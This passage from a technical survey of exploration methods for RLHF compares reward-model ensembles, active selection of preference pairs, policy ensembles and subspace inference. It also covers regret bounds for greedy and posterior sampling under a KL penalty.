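Refitting to numerical scores gives an exact posterior draw if we add random noise to the scores and pull the fit toward a reward vector θ′ drawn from the prior. Ensembles of networks can imitate both kinds of noise.

A randomized prior function replaces the pull toward θ′. Each member is the sum of two networks: a prior network, whose random weights never change, and a correction network, which learns from the labels. For a linear reward, the two methods are identical. If θ = θ′ + w and training adjusts only w, then

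loss(θ′ + w) + (λ/2)·|w|² = loss(θ) + (λ/2)·|θ − θ′|².

In a direction that no comparison has tested, w stays at zero and each member keeps its own random value. The members' predictions therefore differ for unfamiliar responses and converge for familiar ones.

Bootstrap weights, or noise added to the labels, imitate the randomness in the labels, since a judge who saw the same pairs again might choose differently. Ensembles also vary the networks' initial weights and the order of the training batches. Different initial weights can lead a neural network to different peaks of the posterior. This has no counterpart in the linear case, where every starting point leads to the same minimum.

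The ensemble is too narrow if it leaves out either the prior networks or the bootstrap weights. In a direction where the prior has precision λ and the data have curvature F, a linear ensemble with prior networks alone has variance λ/(F + λ)², compared with 1/(F + λ) for the posterior. That is half the correct variance when F = λ and 9% of it when F = 10λ. With bootstrap weights alone, the ensemble is instead too narrow in untested directions, because the weights add no spread there.

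An epistemic neural network is a more general way to represent such samples. It takes a prompt, a response and an extra input Z, called the epistemic index. Each value of Z gives a reward function over all prompts and responses. In an ensemble, Z is the member's number. If every response had its own independent noise instead, two nearly identical responses could seem to differ greatly in reward. PR-LSVI uses a single noise vector for a whole trajectory for a similar reason.

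### A 100-member reward model

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used an epistemic neural network to choose which responses to compare. Their best agent used double Thompson sampling, which picks each response with the probability that it is the best. This agent needed far fewer comparisons than one that didn't explore actively. They updated the reward model but not the language model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, several of the same researchers updated both.

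The agent starts from a Gemma language model with about nine billion parameters. Its reward model uses the same network without the output layer. This backbone turns a prompt and response into a vector called an embedding, and small networks called heads turn the embedding into a reward. At Z = 0, a single head gives the best estimate. For Z from 1 to 100, the model adds the outputs of a fixed prior network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a trained network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. According to the paper, these small networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

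For each batch of 64 prompts, the agent

1. samples 16 responses to each prompt from the current language model;
2. computes, for each of the 120 possible pairs and each of the 100 members, the probability that the judge prefers one response to the other;
3. shows the judge the pair for which this probability varies most across members;
4. updates the backbone and the best-estimate head on the new labels, then trains the 100 correction networks with the backbone frozen;
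5. trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model expects to win.

This isn't posterior sampling, because the agent never acts on a single member's reward function. It uses the ensemble to measure disagreement.

Wu and Sun's query rule can select a pair whose label is almost certain. Using the variance of the preference probability avoids this. If two members estimate the gap at 9 and 10, their probabilities differ by less than 0.0001, whereas estimates of −0.5 and 0.5 give probabilities that differ by 0.24 and a variance about 10 million times as large.

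All 100 members learn from the same labels with the same loss, so they differ only because of their random networks. Based on the linear calculation above, their spread is likely to be too small where data are plentiful. This would be a problem for Thompson sampling, which depends on the width of the distribution. It matters less for choosing the pair with the largest variance, because in the linear case the less-tested directions still have larger variance.

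The paper illustrates the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral". But the ensemble had not yet learned from any labels, so the variance came from random heads and probably reflects mainly how far apart the embeddings are. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from avoiding near-duplicates, which a simple distance measure could also do.

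### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. The simulator scored both responses and drew a label from the Bradley–Terry model, so the agent's assumption that choices follow this model was correct by construction. The same simulator evaluated the final language models by estimating their win rate against the original model on 1,000 new prompts. The experiment therefore measures label efficiency. It doesn't measure regret, because poor responses during training don't count, and it doesn't test calibration.

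The researchers compared four agents on up to 200,000 training prompts. Offline RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the original language model, then trains the reward model and the language model once. Periodic RLHF repeats this process after every 25,600 labels, using the latest language model to generate responses. Online RLHF updates both models after every batch and gets a label for a random pair of the 16 responses. The fourth agent adds the ensemble and its rule for choosing pairs to online RLHF.

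The fourth agent matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Better uncertainty estimates account for only part of this reduction. The agent also collects labels on responses from a steadily improving language model, and it adds a small positive constant to each training signal. Without this constant, the performance of online training eventually collapsed.

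Online RLHF shares both of these advantages, so it is the right baseline for judging the ensemble. The paper reports a large further gain from exploration, but shows it only as a curve and doesn't state how many labels were saved. It also doesn't compare the ensemble with an agent that picks dissimilar responses without one.

The paper's projected 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. It comes from fitting a curve to each agent's results and extending the offline RLHF curve from 200,000 labels to a billion.

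The online agents reduce the number of labels needed more than they reduce computation. They generate about 32 responses per label, because they sample 16 for each prompt they request a label for and 16 for each of another 64 prompts used only for training. Offline RLHF generates about four per label. To reach the same performance, the ensemble agent generates roughly 640,000 responses and offline RLHF generates 800,000.

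### When good responses make poor training data

Double Thompson sampling did much worse in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways to choose pairs for labeling when the labels will later train a different model. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters generated responses. An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen four-billion-parameter reward model estimated the rewards, and a selection rule picked two responses.

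The judge was another language model, Qwen 3 235B, which scored each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The response with the higher average won. Melikidze and colleagues used the labeled pairs to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO and to train a separate reward model.

Double Thompson sampling draws random scores for all the responses twice and takes the best response from each draw. A reversed version takes the best from one draw and the worst from the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality, and InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. MaxMin takes the best and the worst of all 30 responses as scored by its judge, without using the ensemble.

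In the table, "quality lost" is twice the best available score minus the sum of the two responses' scores, which corresponds to regret in one round. The last two columns give the improvement over the base model. The language model's improvement is averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward model's is measured on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Quality lost | Gap between winner and loser | Language model | Reward model |
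|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.41 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Random pairs | 1.76 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.03 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DeltaUCB | 3.03 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Reversed Thompson sampling | 3.13 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| MaxMin | 3.32 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Double Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of these rules, but its data were less useful than random pairs for training the language model. It usually chose two excellent responses, so the model had little contrast to learn from. The rules that paired a good response with a poor one worked best. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by reversed Thompson sampling or DeltaUCB produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs.

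In this experiment, a bad response wasted only the computation and the label used on it, so low regret was the wrong goal. Dwaracherla and colleagues may have had more success with double Thompson sampling because they were training a reward model to choose better among a fixed language model's responses. Comparisons between strong candidates are more useful for training such a model.

The large quality gap explains most of the improvement, since MaxMin achieved nearly the same result without any uncertainty estimate. Melikidze and colleagues tried score ranges of one and two standard deviations around the ensemble's mean, but not zero, so it isn't clear whether the ensemble's uncertainty helped. When they used responses from only the 15 largest models, the improvement from reversed Thompson sampling fell from 0.112 to 0.017, which also suggests that it came from the quality gap.

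Their double Thompson sampling also scores each response independently, choosing uniformly within one standard deviation of the mean, instead of drawing a member of the ensemble. The scores have only a third of the ensemble's variance, and they can't reach the true reward when the mean underestimates it by more than one standard deviation. They also don't form a single consistent reward function. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against ensemble sampling.

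The ranking also depended on the training method. With IPO instead of DPO, double Thompson sampling improved the language model by 0.128, and random pairs improved it by 0.123. With SimPO, the improvements were 0.103 and 0.166, respectively. For reward models, the advantage of the new rules is uncertain. In separate tests with five random seeds, reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random pairs in the table, though the settings may have differed.

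Scoring single responses creates another problem for an ensemble. Adding a constant to all of one head's rewards changes no comparison, so the heads' rewards can drift apart in ways that look like uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues add a penalty that keeps rewards centered near zero. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* avoids the problem by comparing preference probabilities, in which the constants cancel. Melikidze and colleagues also pull each head toward its random starting weights, which serve as the prior draw θ′, but this pull weakens as training proceeds.

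Training the ensemble and choosing the pairs took about 32 GPU-hours on one dataset, compared with 600 for generating the responses and another 600 for judging all of them in advance.

### An ensemble of policies

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, dispense with the reward model and keep an ensemble of policies. Their method uses a standard penalty that discourages a policy π from moving far from a reference policy π_ref. If π maximizes expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref, then the reward of a response a is

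r(a) = β·[log π(a) − log π_ref(a)] + constant.

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward function, and the policy's probabilities determine that function up to a constant. If these reward functions are approximate posterior samples, picking a policy at random amounts to Thompson sampling with this penalty, and the agent doesn't need a separate planning step.

The 16 policies share one language model and differ only in a small adapter on its output layer. Each policy draws its own Poisson(1) weight for every new response. According to the earlier first-order calculation, this should produce about the right variance once there is plenty of data. But the policies have no random prior and their adapters initially have no effect, so they all start out identical, whereas exact posterior samples would vary most at the start. In the best runs, the policies diverged within the first 5% of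 training and then slowly converged. Menet and colleagues tuned the adapters' learning rate to produce this pattern, so the spread among the policies doesn't depend only on the evidence.

The ensemble increased running time by 7.7% and peak memory by 16.8% for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on a single H200 GPU. An ensemble of 8 performed about as well as one of 16.

POETS learns from numerical scores, which came from programs in all the experiments. Replacing its squared loss with a logistic loss on reward gaps would make each member's training a weighted form of DPO, but Menet and colleagues don't test this.

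The experiments mainly measure how quickly the agent finds high-scoring outputs. In a protein-design task, POETS used ProtGPT2, a 0.7-billion-parameter model. After 4,000 evaluations, its best protein scored 82 on average over 25 runs, or 92 when the agent also reused recent batches. In a quantum-circuit task, the version that reused data reached 11.5 after 8,000 evaluations, compared with 10.3 for GRPO, a common training method that uses a single policy. A simple evolutionary search with no language model reached 12.9.

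Menet and colleagues tested the ensemble's calibration by measuring the correlation between its variance and its squared error on three molecular-design tasks. The correlation was between 47% and 50%, close to the maximum of 57.7% for perfectly calibrated Gaussian predictions. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would be the same even if every variance were 100 times too large, which would make Thompson sampling explore far too much.

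The evidence that the ensemble helped is better. In a coding task, Menet and colleagues gave GRPO the same kind of fast-learning output layer. GRPO overfitted to the tests it trained on, while the improvements from POETS carried over to hidden tests. Removing the Poisson weights made the policies less diverse. However, training several policies on differently weighted data may also reduce overfitting directly, and the experiments don't separate this effect from exploration. Menet and colleagues acknowledge that their regret theorem covers only exact posterior draws.

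### Laplace approximation and sampling in a subspace

An agent can also train a single network and build a distribution around it. The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior, measures the curvature of the negative log-posterior there, and draws samples from a Gaussian centered at the peak whose covariance is the inverse of that curvature. This works well if the posterior is nearly symmetric. In the red-squares example with one comparison, the Gaussian has mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.49. It gives a 24% chance that red squares are bad, while the exact posterior gives 5.5%.

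The full covariance matrix is also too large for a big network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) allows the weights to vary in only 200 directions. The method trains a network briefly on eight labeled comparisons, saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way, and finds the main directions in which the snapshots differ. An extended Kalman filter keeps a Gaussian distribution over positions in the subspace these directions span. After each label, the filter approximates the preference probability with a linear function and updates the mean and covariance. The agent can then draw as many reward networks as it needs from this distribution.

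The samples ignore all uncertainty outside the subspace. They may also be too narrow within it, because the filter treats the label as the predicted probability plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.07. The actual variance for a near-tie is about 0.25, so the filter treats such a label as about 3.6 times as informative as it is.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, using reward networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. A program generated the labels from each task's built-in reward, and about 5% to 15% of them were wrong. After the eight initial labels, the agent asked for 60 more, either on random pairs or on the pairs expected to reveal most about the network's weights. The experiment tested label efficiency, measured mainly by how well the network predicted new labels throughout learning.

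The baselines were the Laplace approximation, an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which switches off random units to produce different predictions) and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) on the last layer. The table gives differences in normalized prediction scores, averaged over 12 runs. A positive number in the last column means the subspace method did better.

| Method | Gain from choosing pairs actively | Lead of subspace method |
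|---|---|---|
| Subspace | 0.01 | – |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The subspace method learned faster than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace, but neither its lead over MCMC nor its gain from choosing pairs actively was statistically significant. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from learning efficiently from whatever labels it gets, and only a little from using uncertainty to choose better ones.

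Using more networks greatly improved the ensemble. In a smaller test with three runs, the subspace method's final log-likelihood was 0.30 better than the ensemble's when both used five samples, but only 0.05 better when both used 100.

The subspace method was also much faster. Its active version took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for MCMC, largely because the baselines went through all the old data again after every label. When Zhou and Biyik limited the baselines to the same amount of computation per update as the subspace method, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn. They haven't shown that the method works for reward models as large as language models.

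On one task, the subspace method's predicted probabilities were closest to the observed frequencies, but the actively trained ensemble had a better Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Neither measure directly tests the spread of the samples, because a single network can have perfectly calibrated predictions and no spread. Policies trained on the different methods' reward models performed about equally well despite the differences in prediction.

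Zhou and Biyik also tested the methods on crowd-sourced human labels. None of the methods predicted these labels well, and none did better with the pairs it selected than with random pairs. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a model of a single judge can't capture.

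## Whether random exploration is needed when the policy stays close to a reference model

Language-model developers commonly use the same penalty as POETS, usually with a reference model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. A policy trained this way stays random, so it keeps trying responses with lower estimated rewards. If that provides enough exploration, the agent can fit a reward function and doesn't need a posterior sampler.

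### The KL-regularized objective

For a given prompt, let π_ref(a) be the probability that the reference model produces response a. The agent maximizes

J(π) = E[r(a)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where a is drawn from π, and β > 0 is the weight of the penalty, as in POETS. The best policy is

π*(a) = π_ref(a)·e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The exponential is never zero, so π* gives positive probability to every response that the reference model can produce. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each probability is within a factor of e^(1/β) of its value under the reference.

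Suppose the reference produces two responses, A and B, equally often. B is better, but after some unlucky labels the fitted reward puts A ahead by 1. An agent that maximized only the fitted reward would always choose A, so if it drew both responses from its own policy, it would never compare A with B and never find its mistake. With β = 1, the regularized policy still chooses B 27% of the time. Two draws from it differ in 39% of rounds, and each label on such a pair is evidence about which response is better.

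### Greedy sampling and its logarithmic regret

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that this built-in randomness can be enough. In each round their agent

1. draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference model;
2. asks the judge to compare them;
3. fits a reward to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood;
4. adopts the policy that maximizes the regularized objective for the fitted reward.

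A "greedy" agent here uses the fitted reward as it is, with no bonus or added noise, but it need not always pick the top response.

The regret in their theorem is the total regularized value lost by the current policies. With rewards between 0 and 1 and N candidate reward functions, the proof bounds it by

(4/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·dim·log(NT/δ),

where dim is a version of the eluder dimension. (The theorem itself gives the exponential factor as e^(1/β), which is smaller than the proof supports.) For fixed β, regret grows only as log T, whereas the earlier bounds grow as √T.

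The improvement comes from the KL penalty, which makes the loss in value quadratic in small reward errors. The value that a policy π loses is exactly β·KL(π, π*). In the two-response case, if π* chooses B with probability p, an error of ε in the fitted reward gap reduces the value by about p(1 − p)ε²/(2β). Without the penalty, a small error can switch the agent completely from one response to the other, so the loss can be as large as the error.

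*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) replaces the eluder dimension with log T. Any two policies the agent might adopt give each response probabilities within a factor of e^(2/β) of each other. Data from past policies therefore cover the responses the next policy may give, and the average squared error after t rounds is at most of order e^(2/β)/t, up to logarithmic factors. Summing 1/t over T rounds gives the log T.

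Neither bound counts the response drawn from the reference. The definition of regret used for PbTS and RPO counts both policies, and under it the greedy agent's regret would grow linearly. In the two-response example with a true gap of 1, the reference loses 0.12 per round at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 0.1. This loss doesn't matter if only the trained model will ever serve users, but it does if people have to use both responses.

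In simulations with six responses, five-dimensional features and a penalty of β = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling performed about as well as optimistic methods, though its regret was slightly higher in later rounds. There is little reason to build a posterior sampler for a one-step problem with a penalty this strong.

### Learning only which response is best

An agent can identify the best response long before it assigns the right probabilities to all the others. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures regret by the response that the fitted reward ranks first, ignoring the random responses drawn to collect labels. By this measure, greedy learning's total expected regret stays below a constant however long it runs.

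The proof assumes that the true reward is in the agent's class, that the class is compact, and that the agent finds the best-fitting reward function exactly. It also assumes that every reward function in the class scores its best response above all others by at least some fixed margin. Then any function that scores the wrong response highest fits the labels worse than the true reward does by a fixed amount on average. The chance that such a function still fits best shrinks exponentially with the number of labels, so the sum of these chances is finite.

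The margin condition rules out most of the reward classes considered so far. If two linear rewards have different best responses, some weighted average of them has a tie for the best response. RPO's class contains every reward vector up to a given length, so it includes all such averages and violates the condition. A finite list of well-separated reward functions can satisfy the condition.

The constant can also be enormous. For pairwise comparisons it grows like e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference model's average reward. With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and about 6 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.1.

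Kang's simulation used β between 1/3 and 1, with six responses and 50 runs per setting. The fitted reward identified the best response almost every time well before round 100. The test was relatively easy because Kang searched for a problem in which the best response always led by at least 0.2.

### When the penalty is weak

Both kinds of guarantee for greedy methods weaken quickly as β falls. The table uses the earlier example of the agent that wrongly puts A ahead by 1 and draws both responses from its own policy. The last column gives the factor in the regret bounds of Wu et al. and Wang et al.

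| β | Rounds that compare A with B | e^(2/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 55 |
| 0.1 | 0.009% | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.02 | less than 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Penalties used in practice can be near the bottom of this table. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites values of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. The factor depends on the range of rewards divided by β, so a reward model with a range wider than 1 would make it larger still.

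The bounds may be too pessimistic, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. It isn't necessary in the two-response example, because drawing the second response from the reference makes the pair differ in half of all rounds, whatever β is. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the factor, by assuming that the available responses cover every direction of feature space well enough. Its bound for greedy sampling grows as (log T)²/β, and a second bound, of order √T, doesn't depend on β. The results hold for any strongly convex penalty, not only KL.

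Without good coverage, the delay can be exponential in 1/β. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, studied online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and has no exploration bonus. They constructed a two-response problem in which the reference rarely produces the better response. With at least constant probability, the agent loses at least 1/8 in every round for e^(1/(8β))/2 rounds, or about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

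Drawing one response from the reference doesn't solve this problem if the reference almost never produces the right one. Suppose the best response is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the reference produces the best response once in a billion draws. A policy that always produces it incurs a penalty of β·log(10⁹), which is only 0.41 at β = 0.02. The regularized objective is therefore much higher for this policy than for the reference, but an agent that waits for the reference to produce the best response would need about a billion rounds. A posterior sampler could do better if its reward model generalizes, because it might draw a reward function that scores responses of this kind highly before it has seen one.

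Wang and colleagues compare their bound with one for an optimistic method, which is of order dim/β and has no exponential factor. Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better guarantee when e^(2/β)·log T is less than dim. With dim = 100 and log T = 10, this requires β above about 0.87. They also tested both methods on a small problem with numerical rewards, three prompts and three responses, for β between 0.0005 and 2. Over 10 runs of 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but the optimistic method did better when the penalty was weak enough.

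Experiments on language models also suggest that deliberate exploration can help. Xie and colleagues' XPO adds a term to the DPO loss that pushes the policy away from responses typical of the reference. In a preliminary test, it matched several DPO variants with significantly fewer labels. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bases its exploration bonus on which directions past comparisons have covered, and reports improvements over strong online baselines. The method in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) searches for opponents that expose poorly tested parts of the preference model. It outperformed its baselines on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of computation, but it also adds a term that stabilizes training, so exploration may not explain the whole gain.

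### Optimism can choose the wrong comparisons

An exploration bonus doesn't help if the agent compares the wrong responses. Li and Yan prove this for VPO, an optimistic method that favors reward functions under which the best policy has a large advantage over a fixed calibration policy. VPO draws both of the responses it compares from its current policy.

In their example, the reference produces three responses equally often. The first is worth 1 and the others 0, and the calibration policy mostly chooses the first. The bonus therefore favors reward functions that rank the first response last. If the first comparison leaves that response out, VPO gives it the lowest possible reward and almost stops producing it. The agent keeps comparing the other two responses, and those labels can't correct the mistake. With probability at least 16%, it loses at least 1/2 per round for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds,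 where r_max is the largest reward the agent considers possible. At r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Drawing the second response from the reference would fix this example, because the best response would then appear in a third of the draws. XPO and the greedy algorithm both do this. But Li and Yan give a second example in which this approach fails. Two good responses are worth 10 and 8, and the reference produces each with probability 1 in 1,000. Otherwise it produces a bad response worth 0. Both good responses almost always beat the bad one, so the labels don't show which good response is better, and the optimistic fit gives both the maximum reward. At β = 0.1 the agent then loses about 0.93 per round. This usually continues until the reference produces a good response, which takes 500 rounds on average.

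This failure can happen without the bonus. A greedy agent that has tried both good responses and seen each win every time would fit the same rewards. Wu and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which keeps κ near 5, whereas here it is about 22,000.

Li and Yan solve this by comparing the current policy with the previous round's policy and measuring the bonus relative to the previous policy too. PbTS, RPO and PR-LSVI already use this comparator. In the second example, the two good responses are then compared with each other in about half of the rounds, and the better one is preferred 88% of the time, so a few dozen labels are enough to tell them apart.

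For a finite list of responses and no prompts, Li and Yan prove a regret bound of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)) that depends only polynomially on the number of responses and the reward range. The exponent is 0.505 at β = 0.02 and 2/3 at β = 1. They conjecture that regret must grow faster than √T if the exponential factors are removed. Their bonus, like the one in Feel-Good Thompson Sampling, can give the fitting objective several peaks.

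### Posterior sampling with a fixed penalty

A posterior sampler can also benefit from the quadratic loss. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, study an agent whose goal is to draw from π*, the reference distribution "tilted" toward high rewards. Their algorithm TS² (Thompson sampling for sampling) draws a reward function r̃ from the posterior, then draws a response from the regularized policy π̃ that is best for r̃. Its Bayesian regret is at most of order

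min( √(DT), D/β ),

up to logarithmic factors, where D measures the complexity of the reward class and is about d² for a linear reward with d features. Neither term contains an exponential in 1/β. With D = 100, the second term becomes the smaller one after about 10,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 250,000 at β = 0.02.

The exponential disappears because, as in the earlier proof for exact draws, r̃ and the true reward r* have the same distribution. Swapping them shows that KL(π̃, π*) and KL(π*, π̃) are equal on average. Adding the two makes the normalizing constants cancel, and the expected loss in a round is

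½·E[ Σₐ (π̃(a) − π*(a))·(r̃(a) − r*(a)) ].

By the same swap, this is at most the expected error in predicting the reward of the response the agent is about to draw, which gives the √T term. The two policies also differ by an amount roughly proportional to the reward error divided by β, so for small errors the product is quadratic in the error, which gives the logarithmic term. A greedy agent's fitted reward doesn't have the same distribution as the true reward, so the proof for greedy sampling has to use the likelihood ratio instead, which brings in the exponential.

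The theorem assumes numerical rewards and exact sampling, and Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh report no experiments. The formula for the expected loss would also hold with comparisons, since adding a constant to either reward function doesn't change its value. A preference-based proof would have to show that the labels reduce these errors quickly enough, and κ would presumably appear in that part of the proof. Approximate sampling would add the sampler error discussed earlier.

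### Without the penalty, or over many steps

If the aim is to maximize reward and the penalty is only a training device, a fixed β leads to linear regret even after the agent has learned the reward perfectly. In the two-response example with a true gap of 1, the optimal regularized policy at β = 1 keeps choosing the worse response 27% of the time.

The agent could use a smaller β for longer runs. If the reference produces the best response with probability q, the average loss in reward exceeds the average regularized loss by at most β·log(1/q). But if β shrinks much faster than 1/log T, the greedy bound no longer grows more slowly than T. Setting β = 4/log T makes e^(2/β) equal to √T, but the bound on the extra loss shrinks only as 1/log T. After a million rounds with q = 10%, the bound on the average loss is still about 0.67. For TS², the √T bound doesn't depend on β, so the agent can set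 β = 1/√T and keep its unregularized Bayesian regret at order √T, up to logarithms and the factor log(1/q).

The greedy theorems also cover only one-step problems. A language model's answer to a single prompt fits this setting if the whole answer counts as one action. In a control task with H steps, total rewards can reach H, so the same argument would give a factor of e^(2H/β), before accounting for the need to learn unknown dynamics. Coverage also worsens as tasks get longer. If a task requires choosing correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, a reference policy that acts at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. With a penalty on the whole trajectory and β = 0.1, always choosing correctly incurs a penalty of 1.4, so the objective favors it whenever success is worth more than that. An agent that relies on the reference for exploration would still rarely see a success.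 The noise in PR-LSVI's value iteration is designed for this situation.
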